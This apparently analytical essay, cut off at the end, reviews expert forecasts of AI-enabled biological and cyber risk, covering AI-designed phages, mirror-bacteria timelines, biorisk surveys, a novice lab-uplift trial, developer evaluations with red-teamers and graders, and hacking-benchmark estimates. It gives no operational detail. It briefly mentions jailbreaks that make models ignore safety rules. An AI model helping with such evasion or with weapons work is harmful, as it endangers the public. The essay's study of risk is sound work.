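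In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI models called Evo to design complete genomes for working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The models learn from genome sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The researchers' template was ΦX174, a well-studied phage with a genome of about 5,400 DNA letters. They made and tested about 300 of the generated genomes, and 16 produced phages that could infect *E. coli* and multiply. One had a genome only 93% identical to that of its closest known natural relative, different enough to count as a new species by a common rule. The models' developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. *Science* published the work in 2026.

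This arguably made the committee's finding out of date. In the body of its report, the National Academies committee wrote that current tools couldn't do "the *de novo* design of a self-replicating organism such as a virus", and these phages are viruses that replicate. The committee had also considered designing viruses from the bottom up with protein-design models, and called it far beyond what existing tools could do. The phage researchers used a model that generates whole genomes, so they didn't have to design each protein separately. The first Evo model had appeared in Science in November 2024, so the approach wasn't completely unforeseeable.

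One can also argue that the committee and the phage researchers meant different things. The same chapter describes zero-shot design as *de novo* design without an existing example, and one-shot design as design from a single reference. The phage researchers had a template and had further trained the models on its natural relatives. About 95% of the designs failed in the laboratory, so testing was still essential, as the committee had said. The committee's formal conclusion is also narrower than the sentence about viruses in general. It covers only "transmissible biological agents with epidemic or pandemic potential", which excludes a phage that infects *E. coli*.

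The second argument is a good defense of the formal conclusion but not of the broader sentence. A reader told in March 2025 that AI couldn't design a virus would not have expected it to design 16 by September, with or without a template. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether AI could predict how a virus behaves in people, which was the committee's main concern. The committee could have avoided much of the confusion by stating how similar to a natural virus a design can be and still count as *de novo*.

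### The if-then recommendation

The committee didn't try to predict when AI would acquire a dangerous capability. It recommended that the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute adopt an "if-then" strategy, in which they watch for particular developments and decide in advance what each one should trigger. Here are two of the National Academies committee's examples, slightly simplified:

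- If scientists establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence, then evaluate whether AI models can predict or design virulence.
- If models could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", then assess the risk that someone will use them to develop weapons.

The committee regarded data as the leading indicator, since a model can't learn what nobody has measured. It also wanted benchmarks to track progress and capability thresholds that would trigger a risk assessment.

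This approach works even if everyone's forecasts are wrong. If a capability arrives ten years early, so does the response, provided someone notices. The phages are a good test of whether someone would. They were replication-competent, and at least one was arguably novel. But it is unclear whether a method that succeeds about once in 20 attempts can "predictably" generate anything, so one official could reasonably start a risk assessment while another waited.

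The indicator based on data might have given no warning, because the Evo models learned from genome sequences that were already available and mostly came without measurements of what the organisms do. Organisers who adopt if-then rules should therefore watch the models' results as well as the data, and attach a number to words such as "predictably". For instance, they could require an assessment as soon as 1% of the designs work.

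### Toxic chemicals

The National Academies committee thought that designing a transmissible agent was more complicated than designing a toxic molecule. Its report mentions a 2022 paper in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues used machine learning to generate new molecules that a model predicted to be toxic. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, so the result concerned only design. The committee notes that a useful designed molecule must be possible to synthesise, cross the right barriers in the body and interact with the right targets. It adds that current models still struggle to meet many requirements at once.

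The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, has a standing Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts. In its report to the treaty's 2023 review conference, the board saw both risks and benefits in AI, which could help people design chemicals and plan how to make them, but could also help the OPCW analyse data and check that countries are keeping to the treaty. The OPCW has since set up a temporary working group to study AI more closely.

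Diplomats can use this qualitative advice to decide what to monitor, but a risk model would need more specific estimates, such as how much an AI assistant changes the chance that a chemist completes a given step. An advisory board that meets regularly would be well placed to collect such estimates, because it could ask the same question every year and see how the answers change.

### Mirror bacteria

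Amino acids in proteins are almost always left-handed, and natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems and predators recognise other organisms largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not recognise or attack a mirror bacterium.

Stephen Ornes, in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), describes a 2019 meeting at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation to support. John Glass, who attended, recalls that nobody there specialised in immunology or infectious disease. Also in 2019, a philanthropic organisation began to fund the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research on biological risks, including mirror life. Esvelt took concerns about mirror life to the microbiologist David Relman in 2022, and Relman consulted ecologists,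 immunologists and other microbiologists, hoping that one of them would find a mistake. By early 2024 the inquiry had become more formal, and its organisers asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published the resulting warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in Science alongside a technical report. They wrote that the ability to create mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major technical advances. They also recommended that nobody create it. Most of the 38 authors were initially sceptical about the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. This makes their warning more credible, because they were arguing against their own research interests. It lends less support to their timeline, because people who have worked towards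 a goal may be inclined to think it attainable.

In April 2025, members of the group gave more precise figures in the presentation *Mirror life* (2025). They estimated that scientists could plausibly create mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years, but called the timelines highly uncertain. They expected it to take 15 to 30 years by default, and more than 10 years with a dedicated effort costing $500 million to $1 billion. The lower end of the overall range therefore seems to assume a well-funded programme and the upper end ordinary research, so the range is wide partly because funding could vary and partly because the science is uncertain.

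The estimate is based on two lines of research that would have to be combined. Chemists are making larger and larger mirror molecules, and synthetic biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues reason that once both succeed, researchers could build a mirror cell in the same way as an ordinary one. According to Ornes, Glass thinks each field had been largely unaware of the other's progress. A panel drawn from only one field would probably have given a later date.

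Other published figures are similar but don't all refer to the same event. The New York Times (2024) reported that scientists might be able to make all the parts of a mirror cell in 10 to 30 years. Making the parts is an earlier milestone than making a living cell. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps turn out to be difficult. It quotes the chemist Jack Szostak, one of the 38 authors: "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?"

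### Whether the timeline assumes help from AI

Neither the Science article nor the April 2025 presentation mentions AI, so the estimate of 10 to 30 years shouldn't be read as a forecast for a world with a million AI biochemists. Some later comments mention AI, but only briefly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research organisation, says further developments in AI might help a concerted effort with the same budget. According to Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, Relman told an audience that mirror life was likely years away even with AI's help. "Years" could mean three or thirty, so his remark suggests that AI would speed up the work but doesn't indicate by how much.

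The published range doesn't show how many years the authors expected to go to design, to synthesis and testing, and to waiting for funding, so nobody can correct the estimate for AI by dividing it by some factor.

### Ting Zhu's dissent

The best-known dissent comes from Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) argues that creating a mirror organism is "well beyond the reach of present-day science". A cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components. Zhu's group spent nearly four years making one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, a record length. The group has been working on a highly simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from finishing. Even if researchers had every component, they would still have to assemble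 them into a living cell, which nobody had done with natural parts.

Zhu's view does not necessarily contradict the group's timeline, because Zhu gives no date and a technology well beyond present-day science could still arrive in 20 years. Adamala and colleagues also wrote that it would need major technical advances. The two sides may differ less on feasibility than their tone suggests, and their main disagreement is about policy. Zhu wants to keep working on mirror ribosomes because they could speed up the discovery of drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Ornes reports that Adamala and others would draw the line at mirror ribosomes because they think it would be fairly straightforward to get from one to a self-replicating organism.

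Zhu has a professional interest in the outcome, because a ban could stop much of the laboratory's work. But few people have comparable experience of how long mirror chemistry takes, and Zhu's motives don't change the fact that one protein fragment took four years. That figure would be useful evidence for a panel, together with an estimate of how much of the time an AI could have saved.

Zhu proposes a checkpoint instead of a ban. Governments would watch for the first self-replicating cell of natural handedness assembled from biological parts. Zhu argues that a mirror version would be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to write regulations once the natural one existed.

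Less than ten months after the essay appeared, Adamala's group announced SpudCell. Whether it passes the essay's checkpoint depends on what "self-replicating" means. SpudCell divides only a few times and needs ribosomes from a bacterium, so a strict judge would say it fails, though a lenient one might reply that the checkpoint explicitly allows parts from living things. Like the National Academies' "predictably", the checkpoint lacks a number or criterion that would settle the question.

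### The workshop and the RAND studies

Eleven days after Zhu's essay appeared, the National Academies held a two-day workshop on the subject in Washington. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the group that had issued the warning, requested and paid for the workshop. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises 26 presentations and states that its lists of points do not reflect a consensus. Unlike a consensus committee, which has to agree on findings, a workshop is meant to collect views.

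Participants described a synthetic ribosome and an artificial cell as significant technical challenges, even with natural handedness. They pointed out that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and asked how steep the "slippery slope" would be from a mirror ribosome to a self-replicating organism. They also disagreed about terms, with one participant finding "mirror life" too vague and "mirror bacteria" too narrow. The workshop's planning team included AI specialists, but none of the published take-aways or open questions mentions AI.

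The proceedings name the person behind each point, which helps show when someone's position is more complicated than "for" or "against". The biotechnologist Andrew Ellington suggested at the workshop that creating a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Ornes quotes him as doubting that mirror organisms will arrive soon and ranking them about 382nd on a list of threats to humanity. These views are compatible, because a red line may be worth drawing even if the danger is unlikely. Asking Ellington only whether he was worried would have missed one of them.

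The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since published a set of forecasting questions to support RAND's research on milestones. The two it offered as a starting point concern policy. One asks whether major international research funders will restrict mirror biology or require oversight of it by the end of 2030, and the other whether agencies in the US, the EU or the UK will classify it as research that could be misused. Both have a deadline and can be scored, unlike the estimate of "10 to 30 years". But in the announcement, RAND also tells forecasters that mirror life is likely at least a decade away and recommends the technical report as background reading. Forecasters who later predict scientific milestones may anchor on that figure, so their answers wouldn't independently confirm it.

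In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (July 2026) start from the expert view that mirror life could exist within the next few decades. They treat that possibility as enough reason to start planning. Contradicting Zhu's proposal, they argue that adaptive governance, in which rules change as science advances, offers little protection because there are few reliable warning signs. They add that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. They recommend early cooperation with other scientific powers, especially China, and a clear American commitment not to develop mirror life.

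Whether Zhu or Kalra and colleagues are right depends on how long it would take to get from a working natural synthetic cell to a mirror one, which none of these documents estimates. If it takes 15 years, a checkpoint leaves time for a treaty, but if AI shortened that to one year, a government that waited for the checkpoint would probably be too late. An organiser could ask both sides to estimate this interval, with and without a specified AI workforce, and would learn more from the answers than from another argument about whether mirror life is near.

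### Written reports compared with scored estimates

The main advantage of a written report is that readers can see which reason failed. When the phages appeared, biologists could reread the National Academies' chapter and see that the committee's doubts about protein-design models were no longer decisive, while its doubts about predicting disease in humans still held. If the committee had published only a 3% chance of an AI-designed virus by the end of 2025, readers would have known that the result was surprising, but not which part of the committee's reasoning to revise.

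Reports are much worse at recording uncertainty. The estimate of 10 to 30 years for mirror bacteria, for example, comes without a probability. If it is a 90% range, with equal chances of falling outside at either end, the implied chance of mirror bacteria within ten years is 5%. If it is a 50% range, the chance is 25%. "Likely at least a decade away" is no clearer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, which would allow up to a 34% chance within the decade. A government might reasonably respond very differently to a 5% risk and a 34% risk.

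A joint text also hides differences between its authors. All 38 scientists signed the Science article, but some may have expected mirror bacteria in 12 years and others in 60, or never. People who strongly disagreed may have declined to sign, and readers can't tell how many did. A workshop preserves the range of opinions but usually produces no numbers, so nobody can later check which participants were most accurate.

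Findings written in the present tense can also become outdated. "No available tool can design a virus" described the tools available at the time, but people may go on quoting it for years after the tools have changed. A forecast with a deadline at least shows when it stops applying.

An organiser can combine the two formats with fairly little extra effort. After the committee has agreed on its text, each member could privately give 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for a few defined milestones, once assuming ordinary progress and once assuming a specified AI workforce. The report would print each member's answers under a code name, next to the reasons. For dangerous technologies, the organisers would have to withhold some milestones, which would bring the secrecy problems already seen with bomb estimates and weapons panels, but they could still publish the estimates for harmless ones.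 Before July 2026, for example, the mirror-life group and its critics could all have forecast when an ordinary synthetic cell would first copy its DNA and divide. Those forecasts could now be scored, although Adamala, who was building such a cell, would have had an unfair advantage.

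## Biologists' judgments in studies of AI-enabled biological risk

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria gave many reasons but few probabilities. Researchers who study whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic have asked biologists for probabilities as well as reasons, and some of the answers can already be checked. A condition specified in one forecasting study was met years earlier than most participants expected, and a laboratory trial measured something another group of experts had predicted.

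### The 2025 forecasting study

For the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to judge the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

These experts knew the subject much better than a general panel on AI would. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, lists faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a research consortium on engineering biology, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 only in biosecurity and 8 only in laboratory biology. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity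 probably already think the combination is worrying, so the expert group may have leaned towards concern. The organisers also invited superforecasters who had done well in geopolitical tournaments.

Participants first estimated the risk without any assumption about AI. They then estimated the risk in 2028 given each of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, such as reaching a certain score on a test in the first quarter of 2026. Some questions also included safeguards in the scenario.

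| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

If the yearly risk stayed at 0.3%, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3%. If it stayed at 1.5%, the chance would be about 14%. The institute says the superforecasters' results were similar.

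The safeguards would have AI companies keep their models' weights private and prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. They would also legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and orders. With both kinds of safeguard in place, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. This suggests that the experts considered materials a serious obstacle even for someone with excellent advice. The estimates don't measure how well any actual screening scheme works.

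The second and third rows of the table show that the experts' median was slightly lower for an AI that enables half of non-experts to make a virus than for one that does well on a written test, even though the first sounds more alarming. With 46 experts, a difference this small could be noise. The respondents may also have taken the test result as a sign that AI could help trained biologists, who could do worse things than make influenza. An organiser could find out by showing each expert their two answers together and asking them to explain the difference.

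The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect more than the effect of AI's skill at virology. A respondent who has to assume that AI matches top virologists by early 2026 may conclude that AI in general is progressing faster than expected, and so include risks from other abilities, such as designing proteins or evading DNA screening. An organiser could separate these effects by asking one question in which AI improves only at virology and another in which it improves at everything.

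### A condition that came true early

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about why laboratory procedures went wrong and how to fix them. Most participants in the forecasting study thought AI wouldn't match the best team of virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, then compared the two directly and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best team by April 2025. Luca Righetti, who worked on the forecasting study, writes for METR (2026) that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

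The two risk estimates also imply a limit on how likely the experts thought this result was. Let p be the chance of the test result by early 2026, and x the epidemic risk without it. For a consistent forecaster who gives the two median estimates,

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × x.

Since x can't be negative, p can't exceed 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If p were 10%, x would be 0.17%. This is only a rough guide, because the two medians may come from different people, but it fits the late dates most participants gave.

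In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the o3 result was public. The median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, which suggests that informed people don't put the yearly risk at about 1.5%, as one might now expect them to.

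The second survey had a different mix of respondents, so it is an imperfect test of the first. The increase may be missing because experts who imagined an AI that could beat a team of virologists pictured a system from the 2030s with many other abilities. The AI that met the condition was a 2025 chatbot that people had used for months without an epidemic. When a condition comes true, organisers should ask the same experts again, since that is the only way to find out whether they meant their original answers.

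### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether novices could use an AI's advice at a laboratory bench, which a written test can't show. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

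Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with a list of goals but no instructions on which methods or materials to use. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

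Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble parts of the work of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group completed all three, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the results for each task:

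| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Given the success rate they observed without AI, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

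Partial progress is more informative because many people got some way through a task without finishing it. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference. They chose this analysis after finding that the main result was uninformative, which is a reason to treat it as suggestive.

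A biologist who judged the success rate for each task correctly and then multiplied the rates would have underestimated how many novices completed all three core tasks. Multiplying the rates in the table gives 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without it, but the actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. Success on one task wasn't independent of success on the others, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, and a careful person probably did better at everything.

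### How well experts predicted the trial

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents what share of each group would complete the core tasks.

| Group | Median forecast with AI | Median forecast, internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

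The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. All three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed, and all expected AI to help.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. They expected almost a third of complete beginners to finish the core tasks without AI, but only one in 15 did. Perhaps they were thinking of their own students, who also start with little experience but can ask a supervisor when something goes wrong. Skilled people may also forget how hard a task was before they learned it.

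But the virologists' medians imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, a ratio of 1.3. That is close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double success. A ratio of two medians is only a rough summary of a group's beliefs. Still, the virologists may have judged more accurately how much AI adds, although the superforecasters' figures are better for estimating how many novices could do the work.

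How badly the respondents overrated AI also depends on the measure. If 27% of the AI group had succeeded, that would have been about 21 people instead of 4, a gap that bad luck could hardly explain. The median forecasts also imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. That is too high, since the trial's results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of 6. But the forecasts also imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.3, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial therefore refutes the forecast that AI would help many more novices succeed, but it can't rule out that AI doubled their very small chance of success.

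The differences between groups of forecasters are also uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with both kinds of expert, and found no differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level. They then drew many random samples from the forecasters in each group. In just over three-quarters of these, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest. This is modest support for that ranking, and only for a single trial. On other subjects, experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate.

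Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. By Parry and colleagues' own count, only 40% lowered their estimates, although they write that most forecasters revised them slightly downwards. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best.

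Respondents disagreed widely around these medians. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of growing consensus. But by then the respondents had seen both the trial results and each other's forecasts, and seeing the forecasts can narrow a range by itself. Showing half of them only the trial results and the other half only the forecasts would have separated the two influences.

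### Two errors in opposite directions

Experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work. The two surveys had different respondents, so each expert may have made only one of these errors, but neither general optimism nor general scepticism about AI would explain both.

To help a beginner in the laboratory, a model has to be capable of producing the right answer, and has to give it even if the beginner asks the wrong question or leaves out an important fact. The beginner then has to recognise good advice, follow it and carry out the work by hand. The virology test measures little more than whether a model can produce the right answer, because experts wrote its questions and supplied the necessary details.

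Novices lose some of the benefit of AI even on tasks that involve no lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which novices answered biology questions on a computer. With AI they were about four times as accurate as without it, and they beat experts on most of the tests that had an expert baseline. But they were less accurate than the AI models working alone, so they must sometimes have asked the models poor questions or rejected correct answers.

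Many people would attribute the remaining gap in lab work to tacit skill, or know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Some evidence supports this. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that text can only describe. The AI group's belief that AI was helping them also declined between the second and eighth weeks.

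But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. AI seems to have helped more with growing cells than with any other core task, and more than half of the novices working without AI also managed it, far more than the researchers had expected. Yet growing cells is supposed to depend heavily on tacit skill, because beginners have to avoid contamination and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. The AI group did slightly worse than the other group at assembling DNA, even though that task includes a good deal of planning that people can do entirely on a computer, where AI should help most.

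Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the reason in the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt at the DNA task, and 12 succeeded. The original records had made hands-on work appear to be the main obstacle, because they suggested that 56 of the 60 people in the group who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had requested several options, only some of which were correct.

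Twelve successes among 29 people is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original figures imply. If better advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. This estimate could be too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful with their hands. It still shows that wrong advice could account for a large part of the failures.

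This matters for forecasts because the two obstacles will probably not last equally long. A more knowledgeable chatbot won't help beginners much if they fail mainly because they lack hands-on training, but if they fail because the chatbot is wrong, better models will help. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and handle poorly written questions better.

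The conditional estimates need a similar correction. In the 2025 study, a good result on a written test multiplied the experts' median risk estimate by five. Parry and colleagues later asked about a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without it. That result would be much more direct evidence that AI helps people make viruses, but it raised the median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%. The two studies had different respondents, so the difference doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. Still, the experts in the first study may have given too much weight to the written test.

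Righetti, a co-author of the trial, says nobody yet knows whether it understates or overstates AI's effect outside it. An attacker could take more than eight weeks, choose skilled helpers and keep practising with AI at home, which participants could not. But the organisers gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The tasks were also simpler than the real work, and nobody had to combine them into one project.

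### Repeat trials and newer forecasts

Active Site has said it will repeat the trial, and Righetti recommends running such trials about every six months. Four new frontier models came out during this one, so a single trial is soon out of date. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, although a repeat should be easier. No repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing what future trials might find.

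Parry and colleagues already have forecasts for such repeats. After learning the 2025 results, their respondents expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. With 77 people in the AI group, the result would fall in that range only if exactly five succeeded. The range describes how much the respondents' best guesses differed, not how uncertain each person was. It does suggest that many stayed close to the old result, though the evidence about wrong advice gives some reason to expect a higher one.

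The same respondents estimated the risk of an outbreak given different trial results. If half of the AI group completed the core tasks, their median estimate for 2028 would be 1.3%. Stating these estimates in advance makes repeating the trial more useful, because an alarming result would be harder to dismiss afterward.

Trials with trained biologists would help too. A novice may be unable to use advice that a graduate student would understand at once, and experts are probably closer to being able to cause serious harm. Righetti expects these trials to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. New computer-based tests are becoming more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI must interpret raw experimental data,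 including ambiguous images and failed experiments.

The newest LEAP survey on risk, from May and June 2026, covers catastrophes in general. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The estimates depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
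|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures can't replace the epidemic estimates because they cover every way AI could cause a catastrophe, and the threshold is about 800 million deaths instead of 100,000. The published summary has no separate figure for biology. LEAP also asked about much smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert estimated a 62% chance of one by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

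The institute publishes newer forecasts of biological risk in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), but it collects them every week from a group of AI models rather than from biologists.

### How AI developers use biologists

AI companies also depend on biologists when they decide how dangerous a new model is. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two main thresholds for biological risk. A model reaches the lower one if it could substantially help people with basic scientific training to make known weapons, and the higher one if it could help experts develop new threats. No single test settles either question, so the companies combine several kinds of evidence, and biologists contribute to most of them:

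- **Question and rubric writers** devise tasks and decide what a good answer must contain. A rubric is a list of these points with a score for each.
- **Comparison groups** take the same tests as the model, so that the company can say whether it does better than an expert.
- **Trial participants** write plans with or without the model's help.
- **Graders** score the plans and judge whether they would work.
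- **Red-teamers** try to get dangerous help from the model and report how useful it was.

The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing report published with the model, describes a study by Anthropic of 33 biologists with doctoral-level training. The biologists wrote plans for difficult virology tasks and catastrophic scenarios. Those with AI earned an average of 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans had flaws that kept graders from judging them fully workable.

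An average score doesn't measure whether a plan would work. If nine of a plan's ten steps are excellent and the other would ruin the experiment, a rubric that gives each step equal weight would award the plan 90%, even though it would fail. A mediocre plan without a fatal mistake might score 60% and succeed. Companies therefore need to publish how many plans contained fatal mistakes as well as the average score.

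A threshold for uplift can also be too high for any model to reach. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic set a fivefold uplift as the sign of significant additional risk. The group without AI scored 25%, and the group with AI scored 2.5 times as much. If the scale ended at 100%, the highest possible uplift was fourfold, so no model could have reached the threshold. With a comparison group that scores 37%, as in the 2026 trial, the limit would be 2.7 times. A company can avoid this problem by setting the threshold as a number of workable plans, or by checking before the trial that the threshold can be reached.

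The amount of detail reported varies by company and by test. In a 2024 study of GPT-4, OpenAI reported testing 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. The Claude Opus 4 system card does not specify exactly how much experience the participants in the weapons-planning trial had. A single expert carried out the red-teaming for Anthropic's higher threshold, so readers had no second opinion to compare.

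Disagreement between graders can be as informative as their average. Suppose three biologists score a plan 80%, 75% and 10%. The mean is 55%, but the third grader may have noticed a fatal mistake that the other two missed, or may have misread the rubric. In its system card, a company could list each grader's scores under a code name, state whether the graders knew which plans came from people with access to AI, and report how often they disagreed about whether a plan would work. For dangerous tasks, it could publish these figures without the plans.

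Developers also need evidence that the graders are right. A grader who calls a plan workable is making a forecast, and usually nobody will test it. The virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey expected almost five times as many novices to succeed without AI as did. Graders with similar backgrounds may be just as optimistic about what a beginner can do with a good plan. To measure this, a developer could mix in plans for harmless experiments that novices have already attempted, ask the graders to estimate how many succeeded, and compare their estimates with the laboratory's records.

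## Cybersecurity experts and the step from benchmarks to risk

To work out from an AI model's score on a hacking test how much damage criminals could do with it, someone has to estimate how many people would attack with the model's help, how often they would succeed and how much damage each successful attack would do. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, asked cybersecurity experts for such estimates in two 2025 studies. AI has since become far better at the tests on which the experts based their answers, so it is possible to check how well the estimates still hold.

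### One step of an attack

SaferAI's March 2025 pilot study concerned a criminal group that breaks into a large American company to steal data or extort money. Murray and colleagues described the scenario with six numbers: how many such groups exist, how many attempts each makes a year, the chance of success at each of three successive steps, and the damage from a successful attack. They asked the experts about only one of the six, the chance of developing and deploying working malicious software.

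The experts based their estimates on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, they asked the experts how likely the group would be to succeed with a language model's help if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve. They told the experts to assume that the group could use the model's full abilities. Without a model, the chance was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

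The workshop took two hours online and followed the two-round IDEA protocol. For each puzzle, the experts had 7.5 minutes to read a description and enter a private estimate, 5 minutes to see and discuss the others' estimates, and 2.5 minutes to revise their own. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and 9 took part, but 2 had to leave after an hour. Seven answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misreading the question, which left five people's estimates for the harder puzzles.

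From these answers, Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. The individual answers are more revealing. The experts had worked in two separate groups, and these are their final estimates:

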